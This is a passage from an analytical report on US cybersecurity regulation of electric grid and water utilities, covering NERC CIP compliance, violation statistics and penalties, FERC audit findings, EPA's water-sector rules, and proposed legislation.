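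Newer standards tend to set a goal and leave the method to the utility, and 14 participants said these were difficult too. Seven said that small utilities lack the staff to design their own solutions and want step-by-step instructions. One described a large utility's attitude as "do not tell me what to do."

Zero tolerance draws complaints because even a rare mistake counts as a violation. A utility with 1,000 devices that reviews patches for each one every 35 days carries out about 10,000 reviews a year. If it gets 99.9% of them right, it still has about ten violations to document, report and correct. Most such lapses end without a fine, so the burden is mainly staff time. Thirteen participants wanted longer deadlines for routine tasks such as patch reviews.

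Utilities have to report attempts to compromise their systems, but they see hundreds or thousands of suspicious events a day, and the standards don't say clearly which ones count as attempts. One participant said that a utility could report "a bunch of noises" or nothing. Eight said that utilities hold back reports because they don't trust the agencies or don't know what will happen afterward. Two utilities with identical experiences could therefore file very different numbers of reports, so their incident counts may not be comparable.

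The 22 participants are not a random sample, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to pass the invitation on. The researchers describe the results as illustrative. Most participants had experience on the utility side and so had reason to stress the burden of the standards. Many also make their living from the standards, which may help explain why everyone called them useful. The interviews concentrated on problems, so the long list of complaints doesn't show that the problems outweigh the benefits.

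### How extra rules can displace other security work

Massacci and colleagues modeled why compliance might crowd out security by comparing two pure types of regulation. In a rules-based system, the regulator writes detailed requirements, audits companies and fines those that fall short, but a company that followed every rule isn't liable if an attack succeeds. In a risk-based system, a company chooses its own defenses, isn't audited, and pays a penalty if an attack disrupts service. They class the United States as mostly rules-based and Britain as mostly risk-based.

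In the model, a company divides its security spending between meeting the rules and dealing with the risks it has identified for itself:

company's payoff = allowance − spending on rules − spending on its own priorities − audit penalties − (fines + losses) × chance of a successful attack

The allowance is what the regulator lets the company collect from customers. Both kinds of spending lower the chance of a successful attack, with diminishing returns, and the attacker adjusts its effort in response. The regulator can raise the penalty for failing an audit or for suffering an attack.

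Companies in the model do nothing when both penalties are low. When audit penalties dominate, they spend only on the rules and stop assessing their own risks. This shift can be abrupt, and a fixed budget makes it more likely. For example, suppose a company has $10 million for security and spends $4 million on the rules and $6 million on threats it has identified itself. If new rules raise the cost of compliance to $9 million, only $1 million is left for those threats. The company becomes less secure if the extra $5 million of compliance work stops fewer attacks than the measures it replaced.

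The same reasoning favors rules where companies were already doing little. Nearly all the utilities that FERC interviewed after the Aurora warning were still vulnerable, so a new rule would have displaced few effective measures against that attack. Massacci and colleagues accept that a minimum standard makes sense in the United States, where nearly 400 transmission companies range from multinationals to tiny local firms and one company's weakness can hurt the others.

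The model describes possible outcomes, not observed ones. Massacci and colleagues calibrated it to one company, National Grid, which operates in both countries. They had no data on attackers' effort or gains, so they tried a range of values.

Many of the security leaders they consulted favored detailed rules for less experienced companies and more freedom for those with established risk management. This fits what Sahin's participants said about small and large utilities. The CIP standards mostly do the opposite, placing the most detailed duties on the systems that could do the most harm, which often belong to large companies with their own experts. That is a sensible way to limit damage, but it gives small utilities the least instruction.

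### The "checkbox compliance" charge

Critics of the standards say that utilities complete paperwork to satisfy auditors instead of making the grid safer. They claim both that compliance takes effort that adds little security and that the rules have made the grid no safer, or even less safe.

The interviews support the accusation of wasted effort. One participant knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one person. Others described mock audits in which a consultant played a hostile auditor so that staff could rehearse their answers. These accounts come from people who had to do the work, and nobody in the study measured how much the hours improved security. Still, eight of the participants had been auditors, and everyone agreed that preparation takes a great deal of time.

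The accusation that the rules fail to improve security has much less support. Aaron Clark-Ginsberg of the RAND Corporation and Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University found that the standards "reduced many but not all cybersecurity risks, and at times may have worsened them", according to CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), a research institute's summary of their study. They sought evidence from technical experts, compliance officers and regulators, according to CISAC's *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, the project's page at Stanford. They kept their questions general to protect sensitive information, so the study rests on expert judgment and not on tests of utilities' defenses.

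The companion paper *Beyond regulatory capture* argues that people developed expertise in protecting the grid partly through the political process of regulation, so regulators could not borrow it ready-made. Sahin and colleagues, summarizing that work, say the process helped bring together office computing specialists and the engineers who run grid equipment. If so, the standards changed more than paperwork. Sahin and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study, Ladendorff's *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability*, as evidence of better procedures and greater awareness of security among utilities.

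Even a severe critic of the standards accepts, in *How can we effectively regulate grid security?*, that they have made the bulk grid much more secure, but warns that within a few years people may see them as doing more harm than good. NERC's chief executive, Robb (2019), told Congress that the standards provide a baseline and that "security cannot be achieved through standards alone."

This evidence supports the criticism that the standards waste effort on checkbox compliance, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad overall. The hours that staff spend on audit files count against the standards only if utilities would otherwise have spent them on better security, and the Aurora interviews suggest that many would not have. The criticism is probably strongest for large, experienced utilities and for requirements that have fallen behind current practice, like the password rule.

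Twelve of Sahin's participants saw promise in audits that focus on the equipment whose failure would do the most damage, so that a missed patch on a minor device would no longer count as much as one at a control center. These audits would give auditors more discretion, but 16 participants said that some auditors know office computing but not grid equipment. An auditor who can't tell a trivial risk from a serious one may find it safer to go back to the checklist.

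## What the grid's audits and penalties show

NERC and its six regional bodies recorded 863 possible noncompliances at US companies in the first half of 2025, about as many as in the same months of 2024. The figure comes from NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) and covers every reliability standard, not only those on security. With 1,492 US companies on the register, that is an average of slightly more than one per company per year. After 17 years of binding rules, this total could mean that many utilities still neglect their duties, or that inspections are thorough enough to catch a single late patch review. To choose between these readings, we need to know how serious the failures are, who finds them, how quickly companies fix them and how often they recur.

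### The violation counts

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Possible noncompliances recorded | 863 | First half of 2025 |
| Share that companies found themselves | Nearly 80% | First half of 2025 |
| Share of processed cases with moderate or serious risk | Under 10% | First half of 2025 |
| Noncompliances under the five leading CIP standards | More than 800 | 2025 |
| Noncompliances under the leading operations standard | 89 | 2025 |
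| Fall in the backlog of open cases | Nearly 50% | 2025 |

The last three figures come from a trade publication story, RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). If the second half of 2025 resembled the first, the year's total was about 1,700, and five security standards accounted for nearly half of it. The operations standard with the largest share, PRC-005, requires companies to maintain the relays that disconnect faulty equipment.

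In the first half of 2025 the three security standards with the most reports were CIP-007, on patches, passwords and accounts; CIP-010, on changes to system settings; and CIP-004, on training and access rights. All three involve tasks that staff repeat constantly, and NERC expects more failures where there are more chances to fail. A utility has to check for patches every 35 days but may go years between tests of a relay. So the number of reports doesn't show that utilities are worse at security than at maintenance.

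The 800 failures are surprisingly few for the number of tasks. About 400 companies have to meet most of the security standards, so they would average about two each if they accounted for all 800. But a large utility that got 99.9% of its patch reviews right would still have about ten lapses a year. Part of the gap exists because one record can cover many instances of the same lapse. The rest could reflect near-perfect work or lapses that nobody noticed, and we can't tell which from the totals.

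Companies found nearly 80% of the reported failures themselves, and audits or other outside checks found the rest, at least 170. NERC sees frequent self-reports as a sign that a company is good at detecting its own mistakes. That is reasonable, because a company has to look for lapses in order to report them. Companies also know that an auditor may find a lapse anyway, and that reporting it first will count in their favor when the regional body sets the penalty.

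But the 80% figure covers only the failures that somebody found. Auditors often check a sample of a company's records. If an audit covers a tenth of a company's devices and finds three unreported lapses, the company probably has about thirty, but only three enter the statistics. Companies could therefore be detecting well below 80% of their failures.

Fewer than one in ten of the cases that NERC and the regional bodies processed in the first half of 2025 posed a moderate or serious risk. The rest posed minimal risk, and such cases normally end without a fine. Some of the moderate cases also ended without one, so at least nine in ten lapses probably cost the company only the repair and the paperwork. The regional bodies assign the risk ratings, and a body with a long queue of cases has some reason to be lenient. Each year, NERC and FERC staff check a sample of the cases closed by the quickest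 routes.

The backlog measures how fast the enforcers work and is little evidence of how utilities behave. By the middle of 2025 the regional bodies had cleared nearly 18% of the cases left from 2024 and earlier, and by the end of the year the whole backlog had fallen by almost half. Quicker decisions help deterrence, since a company that waits years for a ruling may have replaced the equipment and staff involved.

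### The $10 million penalty and other large fines

The largest fine NERC has made public under the security standards is $10 million, in a notice of penalty it filed in January 2019. The notice covered 127 violations by a group of affiliated companies, mostly between 2015 and 2018. Reviewers judged 13 of these a serious risk, 62 moderate and 52 minimal, and considered the combined risk serious. The companies reported some of the violations themselves, and auditors found others.

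NERC put much of the blame on management, saying that senior leaders had paid too little attention to the security program and that departments worked in isolation from one another. Many of the failures had gone on for a long time or happened repeatedly. The companies settled and agreed to set up a central office to oversee compliance. They also promised new company-wide tools for managing access, logging visitors and tracking changes to equipment, which indicates that many of the failures were in those areas.

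The notice left out the companies' names, but news organizations, including E&E News, identified the group as Duke Energy. Duke had revenue of about $24.5 billion in 2018:

$10 million ÷ $24.5 billion = 0.04%

The fine equaled about three and a half hours of the company's revenue. For a household with an income of $80,000, the same share would be $33. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, far below the legal maximum. On financial grounds alone, a company of this size would have little reason to fear such a penalty. The reforms probably cost much more than the fine, and they also took up senior managers' time.

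Routine compliance costs the industry more than its largest known security fine. FERC estimates that the paperwork for the security standards takes 833,369 hours a year and costs about $64 million, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes federal rules. A company could therefore expect to save more by skipping the routine work than it would lose in fines. Most companies appear to do the work anyway, perhaps because auditors ask for the records and managers dislike being out of compliance.

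In 2018 NERC published a penalty of $2.7 million against another unnamed company, which news reports identified as Pacific Gas and Electric. A contractor had copied the company's data to its own network, where more than 30,000 records about the company's equipment were open to anyone on the internet for 70 days. An outside security researcher found the exposure. Neither the company's own checks nor an audit had caught it, so the case is evidence of a gap in detection as well as protection.

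Regulators imposed a larger fine than in the 2019 case when Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout, a failure of ordinary operations. The blackout had visible victims, while the violations in the 2019 case had not led to any known outage.

### Why security cases became secret

Until 2020, NERC published its notices of penalty for security violations with the company's name and some technical details removed. Readers could still learn what went wrong, how long it lasted and what the company did about it. Most of what the public knows about the 2018 and 2019 cases comes from these notices.

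Campaigners used the Freedom of Information Act to ask FERC for the names of penalized companies, arguing that customers had a right to know which utilities had broken the rules. In August 2019 FERC and NERC staff proposed a compromise in which they would publish the company's name, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty, but keep the description of the violation secret.

Utilities objected that even this much would help attackers choose targets, and in September 2020 FERC and NERC staff dropped the proposal. Instead, NERC now keeps its filings on security cases entirely confidential and no longer posts redacted versions. Federal law exempts sensitive information about critical energy infrastructure from disclosure, and the staff concluded that these filings qualify.

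The case for secrecy is strongest while a weakness remains open, because a notice that a named utility has not patched its control center would help an intruder. The case is much weaker for a violation that the company fixed three years ago, and weaker still for a penalty amount alone. Publishing a year or two after the repair would meet most of the objection to disclosure, though old descriptions can still reveal how a company arranges its network.

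Utilities might also report less if each report could lead to bad publicity. They find most known violations themselves, so regulators would lose a lot of information from even a modest fall in reporting. Nobody has tested how large the fall would be, and companies were already self-reporting when NERC published the redacted notices.

Secrecy weakens deterrence, because a small fine loses most of its effect if customers and investors never hear about it. Outsiders also can't check whether the regional bodies treat similar violations alike or whether large companies get lenient settlements. The information still public is mostly totals from NERC and anonymous summaries from FERC.

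### What FERC staff found in 2025

FERC has run its own security audits every year since fiscal year 2016, separately from the regional bodies' schedule, though NERC and regional staff take part. The auditors request documents, interview the staff who do the work, watch demonstrations and inspect sites. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) covers "several" companies audited in the year to September 2025. Most of the companies' procedures met the mandatory requirements, but the auditors found possible violations and security risks. FERC has reached the same overall finding every year since 2023.

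A control center that operates generators with a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts or more in one interconnection is rated at least medium impact. Some companies counted only their large plants toward that total and left out small generators on local distribution lines. In one type of case, more than 500 small generators had a total capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, enough to cross the threshold without any large plants. Some companies ran their large plants and small generators from the same room with the same operators.

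FERC reads the rules as counting small plants toward the rating of a control center that also runs large ones, which closes part of the gap that lets many small plants escape the rules. FERC staff had already told companies in 2017 to count both.

Companies can hire contractors to do their compliance work but remain responsible for it, and several failed to check that work. One had handed over most of its program without any oversight. Another paid a contractor to confirm that its firewall rules were current and necessary, but the contractor didn't do it, and the firewall went on allowing unneeded connections. At a third, a vendor missed the test, due every 24 months, of a system that controls door access. A fourth let its contractor scan for weaknesses, interpret the results and decide which to fix first, and took no part itself.

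The firewall case is a real weakness, while the missed door test might not have mattered, yet each counts as a noncompliance.

Two companies used cloud services for security functions, one to control door access and the other to provide multi-factor authentication for remote logins. Neither had a written agreement dividing responsibility with the provider, and neither could demonstrate compliance. FERC acknowledges that the standards "simply do not contemplate" cloud services. For example, the rules require a company to confirm background checks on everyone with access, but a cloud provider is unlikely to share its employees' files.

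Some vendors had told utilities that their products complied with the standards when they met only some requirements. Other utilities had legitimately adopted cloud services for low-impact systems, then fell out of compliance when new equipment raised those systems' rating to medium. Multifactor login generally makes a network safer, so a company could have broken the rules while improving its security. NERC has started a project to revise the standards for cloud services, but until it finishes, violations of this kind will reflect the age of the rules more than the care utilities take.

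### What FERC staff found in 2026

The next report came out on October 13, 2026. Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on the standards, summarizes the report's three lessons in the firm's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*.

Several new solar, wind and battery plants were selling power above the size threshold before anyone had rated their computer systems. Some owners had not registered with NERC, while others had registered but had not applied the rating criteria to the new equipment. FERC traced the problem to confusion over the "commercial operation date," when a plant has finished testing and can start selling electricity. Many of these plants open in stages, each with its own date.

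Suppose a solar farm opens in three stages of 100 megavolt-amperes each, a year apart. The first stage alone exceeds the 75 megavolt-ampere threshold, so the owner should register by the time it opens. An owner who waits for the last stage would operate outside the rules for two years. Several owners told the auditors they had planned to wait, and one had operated above the threshold for more than a year before registering.

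The second lesson also concerned control centers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes two arrangements in which a parent company or a shared contractor ran plants for several registered operators from one control center. Each operator considered only its own plants and rated its systems low impact. If four operators had 500 megawatts each, for example, none would reach the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but the center controlling all four would have 2,000. None of the operators' procedures accounted for the total. The parent company was not registered, so NERC's rules did not directly bind it even though it ran the plants.

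The auditors also found that utilities increasingly use AI tools inside networks covered by the security standards. FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled access. CIP-004 requires companies to authorize each person's access to protected systems and sensitive information, and to withdraw it when the need ends. An AI assistant complicates this because it may be able to read or summarize documents for an employee whom the company never authorized to see them.

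Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells advice on such problems, argues that utilities approve a tool on the assumption that it will stay much the same until the next review. But vendors add features, data connections and new model versions, often without anyone at the utility requesting a change. A tool that could only read documents when the company approved it might later be able to send commands. The consultancy presents this argument as its own analysis, not FERC's, and the audit report creates no new duties for AI tools.

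FERC's lists of audit lessons have become shorter. The law firm Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits* counted 14 principal recommendations in the 2021 report, and RTO Insider's *FERC Report Finds CIP Issues Declining* describes a drop to five a year later. The 2025 and 2026 reports have three each. This is weak evidence of improvement, because staff choose which problems to write up and audit only a few companies, which differ from year to year.

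The repetition of one lesson is more informative. In 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026, FERC staff warned about how companies rated their control centers. The companies and the exact mistakes differed, but each time a company had divided up or left out equipment that an attacker could have reached from one place. Utilities' early lists of critical assets had the same weakness.

### Weak security or close inspection

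Two invented utilities illustrate why a total can mislead.

| | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded noncompliances | 40 | 6 |
| Found by the company itself | 36 | 1 |
| Moderate or serious risk | 2 | 4 |
| Repeats of an earlier failure | 1 | 3 |
| Typical time before discovery | 3 weeks | 2 years |

Utility A has almost seven times as many recorded violations as Utility B, but most people would rather depend on it for their power. It finds its mistakes quickly, they are mostly small, and they seldom recur. Utility B has fewer violations on record mainly because it doesn't look for them.

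NERC's national figures resemble Utility A's more than Utility B's. Companies find most of the known failures themselves, and fewer than a tenth of processed cases are moderate or serious. NERC reports that over the past five years, regional bodies counted a similar past failure against the company in fewer than 16% of moderate and serious cases. About 80% of completed repairs were made within six months of the failure being reported.

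The last two figures look better than they should. The 16% leaves out repeated minor lapses and counts an earlier failure only if a reviewer judged it similar enough. The 80% covers only completed repairs. If 100 companies each report a failure and 70 complete the repair, 56 of them within six months, the published figure is 80%, though only 56% of the failures were repaired in that time.

Repair time also runs from the date the company reports the failure, so a firewall rule that has been wrong for three years counts as a quick fix if the company corrects it two months after reporting it. The time from the start of a violation to its discovery would be a better measure of security, because an intruder could have used the weakness throughout that period. Long-running violations were among the worst features of the 2019 case, but NERC's mid-year statistics don't include how long violations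 lasted.

Other figures suggest weak management. NERC and the regional bodies have assigned causes to 1,800 cases. They attributed more than 40% to either controls that failed to prevent the mistake or missing or poor procedures within a department. Better reminders or clearer instructions might prevent these organizational failures. CIP-007 also had the most moderate-risk cases of any security standard in the first half of 2025, so its high total isn't made up only of trivial lapses.

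The evidence suggests that close inspection explains most of the violation count, but it is much less reassuring about equipment that companies have rated too low or never rated at all. A control center wrongly rated low impact has few duties, so it produces few violations of the rules on patches, passwords or access. When an auditor discovers the error, it may be counted as one violation of the rating standard, even if dozens of protections were missing. A company with a very low count may be careful, or it may have made the rating mistake that FERC keeps finding. Audits that begin by checking what a company has left off its list would help tell these cases apart.

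In 2024, FERC ordered NERC to propose better metrics for judging NERC's standards and enforcement programs. NERC (2025) quotes the aim as a "more objective and systematic approach" from one five-year review to the next. NERC filed its proposals in June 2025.

Changes in coverage will make it harder to compare years. NERC has been adding owners of smaller solar, wind and battery plants to its register, with May 15, 2026 as the effective date for many of them. In its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), WECC, the regional body for the western grid, expected about 150 new owners by then on a list that had 365 US generator owners in February. Many of the new standards for these plants concern their electrical behavior, so total noncompliances could rise after May 2026 without any change in utilities' computer security.

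## Water utilities: guidance, self-certification and the attempt to require inspections

The only federal cybersecurity duty for water utilities comes from section 2013 of America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. It requires each community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, write an emergency response plan and certify to EPA that it has done both. Water utilities do not face audits and fines like those behind the grid's violation record. In 2023 EPA tried to add inspections of utilities' control systems, but it dropped the effort after states and water associations sued. Two bills now before Congress would create binding standards.

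### The 2018 law

*Community water system risk and resilience* (2023), in the U.S. Code, requires the risk assessment to cover six topics, ranging from natural disasters to the handling of chemicals. Computer security appears in a long list alongside pipes, source water and storage. The emergency plan must include strategies for improving security, but the law sets no deadline for carrying them out. If a utility discovers that anyone on the internet can reach one of its pump controllers, it can describe the problem in its assessment, name a firewall as its strategy, and never install one.

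Utilities also choose their own methods. EPA doesn't require any particular standard, method or tool, according to its guide to the law, *AWIA Section 2013/SDWA Section 1433*. The agency offers a checklist and pays a contractor to assess the cybersecurity of utilities that ask.

When a utility has finished its assessment, it sends EPA a certification, which by law may contain only the utility's identity, the date and a statement that the assessment is done. A 2002 law on bioterrorism required systems of the same size to send EPA a written copy of their vulnerability assessments, which the agency kept in a secure location. The 2018 law dropped that requirement, and EPA has since destroyed the old assessments, except those that utilities asked to have back. A central file on the weaknesses of thousands of water systems would be useful to an attacker, which is a good reason not to keep one.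 But without it, EPA can judge an assessment only by sending an inspector to read it.

States enforce almost all other federal drinking water rules. But Congress did not let EPA delegate this one to them, according to *Management Implication Report* (Evans, 2024), a memo from EPA's inspector general. EPA's regional offices oversee it instead. In the latest round, EPA told about 9,930 systems to comply, according to *EPA Accepting Certifications for AWIA Section 2013 2025-2026 Submission Cycle*, a notice from WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing center.

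The latest five-year round began in 2025 and runs to the end of 2026:

| People served | Assessment due | Emergency plan due |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | March 31, 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | December 31, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
| 3,301 to 49,999 | June 30, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |

A utility's emergency plan is due six months after it certifies its assessment, so certifying early moves the plan's deadline forward. Most of the covered systems are in the last group. Their assessments were due less than a month before the attacks of July 2026, and their emergency plans were not due until five months after the attacks.

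In 2022 the inspector general examined how EPA had handled the first round. According to Evans, the agency had not reviewed the quality of the assessments and plans, published guidance on enforcement, or kept accurate contact details for the utilities. EPA knew which utilities had sent a certification but could not tell whether their assessments had been done carefully.

### The 2023 memorandum

EPA next tried to use existing inspections. States regularly carry out a "sanitary survey" of each public water system, a review of whether it can supply safe water, and they can make the utility correct any deficiencies. In a March 3, 2023 memorandum, EPA told states that regulations already required them to evaluate the cybersecurity of any operational technology a water system used, either during the survey or through an equivalent program.

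Sanitary surveys apply to public water systems of every size, about 153,000 in all, or 15 times as many as the 2018 law covers. Many of the smallest have no operational technology to evaluate, but adding cybersecurity to the surveys would have brought a town of 2,000 people with an automated treatment plant under a federal cybersecurity requirement for the first time. A state official would have looked at the equipment, instead of relying on the utility's own account.

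The water associations had opposed the idea before the memorandum came out. In a joint letter of January 25, they asked EPA to withdraw it, according to *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) by the National Association of Clean Water Agencies, which represents wastewater utilities. They thought surveys would be ineffective for cybersecurity and burdensome for utilities and states.

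Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa filed suit on April 17 (Mitchell, 2023, *Three states sue to block EPA from applying new cyber requirements*). They asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit to set the memorandum aside. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the largest professional body in the field, and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), which represents small systems, joined them. On July 12 the court suspended the memorandum while the case continued.

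The central legal question was whether EPA had explained an existing rule or made a new one. An American agency can usually explain its regulations without consulting anyone, but to create a new duty it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments, which EPA had not done. EPA maintained that the duty was already in the survey regulations. When Radhika Fox, the head of its water office, announced the memorandum, she argued that cyberattacks could contaminate drinking water.

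The states and associations replied on several grounds, which the legal blog Regulatory Oversight summarized from their briefs:

- Congress had limited cybersecurity duties to larger systems in 2018 and preferred to help the smaller ones, so EPA had no authority to regulate them.
- EPA had changed its policy on surveys without admitting or explaining the change.
- State survey staff did not have the expertise to evaluate cybersecurity.
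- States carry out surveys every three to five years, which is too seldom to keep up with new threats.
- State public records laws could expose what the surveys found.

The states also objected to the cost, especially in public statements. In its petition, which the law firm Mitchell Williams quotes, Arkansas complained of "increased technology costs" for small and rural systems. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the memorandum would make water bills more expensive at a time of soaring inflation, according to ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023), a notice from the association of state drinking water officials. EPA had offered training, free assessments and help with funding, but utilities would still have had to pay for any repairs a survey required.

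The states' and associations' procedural complaint was serious, but EPA could have answered it by starting again with a public draft. Their complaint about expertise was probably right in many states, since an official who knows wells and chlorine may not know how to examine a firewall. Grid utilities make a similar complaint about some of their auditors. The complaint that surveys were too infrequent to be useful is weaker, because the 2018 law that the associations preferred has a five-year cycle and no inspections. It also partly contradicts their complaint about burden, since such infrequent surveys would not be very burdensome.

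The court never decided who was right. EPA withdrew the memorandum on October 11, 2023. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, Fox (2023) cited the litigation as the reason and encouraged states to keep reviewing cybersecurity voluntarily. The memorandum had been in effect for just over four months, too short a time to learn whether the surveys would have made water systems safer. In November 2023, an Iran-affiliated group broke into the Pennsylvania water system. Even if the memorandum had stayed in effect, the surveys might not have reached that utility in time, because a survey cycle takes several years.

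AWWA (2023) welcomed the withdrawal but called strong oversight of the sector's cybersecurity "critical." It wanted a system modeled on the electric grid's, in which utilities help develop the requirements and EPA supervises. The association had supported that idea since October 2021, so it objected to who would write and check the rules rather than to binding rules as such.

### What EPA's inspectors found

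EPA could still enforce the 2018 law, and it began inspecting more utilities for compliance. In May 2024 it announced that over 70% of the inspected systems had violations, such as inadequate risk assessments and emergency plans.

Compare that with the results of self-certification. EPA's *What's Going On?*, a bulletin for utilities, reported that about 98% of the covered systems had certified their assessments and plans in the first round. If the inspected systems were typical, then out of every 100 covered systems, 98 had certified and at least 70 were in violation. At least 68 must therefore have done both:

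98 + 70 − 100 = 68

However, EPA may have picked utilities it already suspected. The 2% that never certified would be about 200 systems, and if EPA had concentrated on those, the overlap between certified systems and violators could be much smaller. But EPA complained about the content of assessments and plans, so many of the violators had evidently written something, and their certifications showed little more than that a document existed.

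Inspectors also found utilities that had kept default passwords, let all their staff share one login, or failed to cut off former employees' access. EPA described these as failures of good practice. They are more dangerous than an incomplete emergency plan, but the 2018 law doesn't forbid them. A utility that recorded its default passwords in a thorough assessment could comply with the law and still be easy to break into.

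### What the inspector general's scan could see

The inspector general's scan of large water systems didn't rely on visits or documents. Evans reports the results for October 8, 2024. The averages in the last column follow from his figures:

| Most serious weakness found | Systems | People served | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high risk | 97 | 26.6 million | 274,000 |
| Medium or low risk | 211 | 82.7 million | 392,000 |
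| None of these | 754 | About 84 million | 111,000 |
| All systems scanned | 1,062 | Over 193 million | 182,000 |

The scan was passive, so it collected only what any visitor to a network can see. The investigators first identified each utility's internet addresses and domain names, which totaled more than 75,000 addresses and 14,400 domains. A tool of this kind then checks which services respond, what software they appear to be running, and whether that software has known flaws. It doesn't guess passwords or try to break in, so it can't disturb a working treatment plant.

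This method is good at finding a login page that anyone can open or a server that has missed years of updates. It can't show whether the login page still uses the factory default password, or whether an intruder in the billing system could reach the pumps. It may also miss remote pumping stations, which often connect through cellular modems. The modems' addresses belong to the phone company, so a search for the utility's own addresses would not find them.

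The scan can also overstate the danger. Its categories included email security and general computer upkeep, so a "critical" finding might have concerned an office mail server with no link to the water supply. Some cities run their water department on the same network as city hall, so a flaw found there may have nothing to do with water. The investigators said attackers could use the weaknesses to disrupt service or damage equipment, but they didn't test this on any system.

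Size affected the results too. The systems with weaknesses were much larger on average than those without, so although only 29% of the scanned systems had any of these weaknesses, they served 57% of the people. A large utility has more addresses on which something can go wrong, and the scoring also depended on how often a problem appeared. This doesn't show that small utilities are safer, because the scan left out every system serving fewer than 50,000 people, including nearly all those in the attacks of 2026.

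When the investigators tried to warn EPA about what they had found, they learned that the agency had no system of its own for utilities to report cyber incidents, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024), the summary page for the scan. EPA's lack of a reporting system is therefore one reason the sector's incident counts miss incidents.

In 2024, GAO also reviewed EPA's work and concluded that the agency had not assessed cybersecurity risk across the whole sector and had no strategy based on such an assessment. It recommended, among other things, that EPA determine whether it needed more legal authority and, if so, ask Congress for it.

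### Free help for utilities that ask

The federal government has no power to require security measures, so it offers free help. Utilities can get assessments from EPA, and CISA will regularly scan their internet-facing systems and report any weaknesses. These scans miss the same things as the inspector general's, but the results go to someone who can fix the problems. Utilities have to sign up for both services, and those most in need of help may have nobody on staff who would know to ask.

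The Water Watch Center, a private effort that NRWA and a group of volunteer hackers called DEF CON Franklin launched in August 2026, pays security firms to give rural utilities intrusion detection and advice. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that the center was helping utilities in 26 states by late November and that rural systems usually have no security experts on staff. Intrusion detection can notice when someone uses a stolen password, which no outside scan can do, but somebody at the utility still has to respond to the warning.

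### State rules

Some states have gone beyond the federal law. New Jersey's Water Quality Accountability Act of 2017, strengthened in 2021, requires water suppliers with more than 500 service connections to run a cybersecurity program and report incidents to the state. A supplier with 500 connections might serve 1,300 people, well below the federal threshold.

New York proposed rules in July 2025 for community water systems serving more than 3,300 people. Systems serving more than 50,000 would have additional duties, such as network monitoring. Unlike the 2018 law, the proposal called for specific protections.

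Most states do much less, so a utility's duties can depend on the state it is in. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) notes that local utilities are still struggling even as some states strengthen their cybersecurity. No study has compared the security of New Jersey's water systems with that of systems in other states, although New Jersey's rules are old enough to make a comparison worthwhile.

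### Two bills

The two bills in Congress both provide for binding standards and differ mainly in who would write them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2594* (2025) would set up a Water Risk and Resilience Organization modeled on NERC. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on April 2, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5368, would give EPA the authority to write standards. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sponsors it, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota cosponsors it.

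Schiff introduced his bill on August 7, 2026, according to the official congressional record. E&E News reported the date as August 10, and a consultancy's comparison of the bills gives August 13.

| | H.R. 2594 | S. 5368 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | A sector organization that EPA certifies | EPA, with an advisory committee from the sector |
| Drinking water systems covered | Those serving 3,300 or more | All public systems, with different standards by risk and capacity |
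| Wastewater | Systems serving 3,300 or more | Large treatment works only |
| Checking | Yearly self-certification; outside assessment at least every five years | Yearly inspections of a representative sample |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $25,000 a day | EPA's existing powers, or a state's if EPA approves |
| Money | Dues and fees; fines pay for training | $300 million for each of two federal loan funds |

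H.R. 2594 follows section 215, the law that authorizes the grid standards, but gives the regulator less power. FERC must find a grid standard to be in the public interest as well as reasonable and fair. The water bill leaves out the public interest test and directs EPA to defer to the technical expertise of the organization that writes the standards.

The bill would also weaken the regulator's power to reject requirements. If EPA rejected a proposed requirement, it would have 90 days to return it with specific recommendations. The organization could decline them and explain why. EPA would then have to approve the requirement or invite the organization to negotiate, and the bill doesn't specify what happens if the negotiations fail. EPA could order the organization to propose a requirement on a particular subject, as FERC can, but that proposal would go through the same process. Under the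 bill, a dispute like the one over the scope of CIP-015 might end with the industry's version, because EPA would have no clear way to insist on its own.

The maximum fine is about one sixty-third of the maximum for the grid, but it could still be heavy for a small town. A nine-day violation could cost up to $225,000, or $68 for each resident of a town of 3,300.

The number of assessments might be a bigger problem. Assessing 9,930 drinking water systems every five years means almost 2,000 assessments a year, or about eight every working day, before counting any wastewater plants. NERC and its regional bodies oversee only 1,492 US companies, and they don't audit all of those every five years. The organization could let other companies do the assessments, but it would first have to find enough people who understand both water treatment and computer security. The organization would also be new,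 whereas NERC had existed for almost 40 years when the grid's rules became binding.

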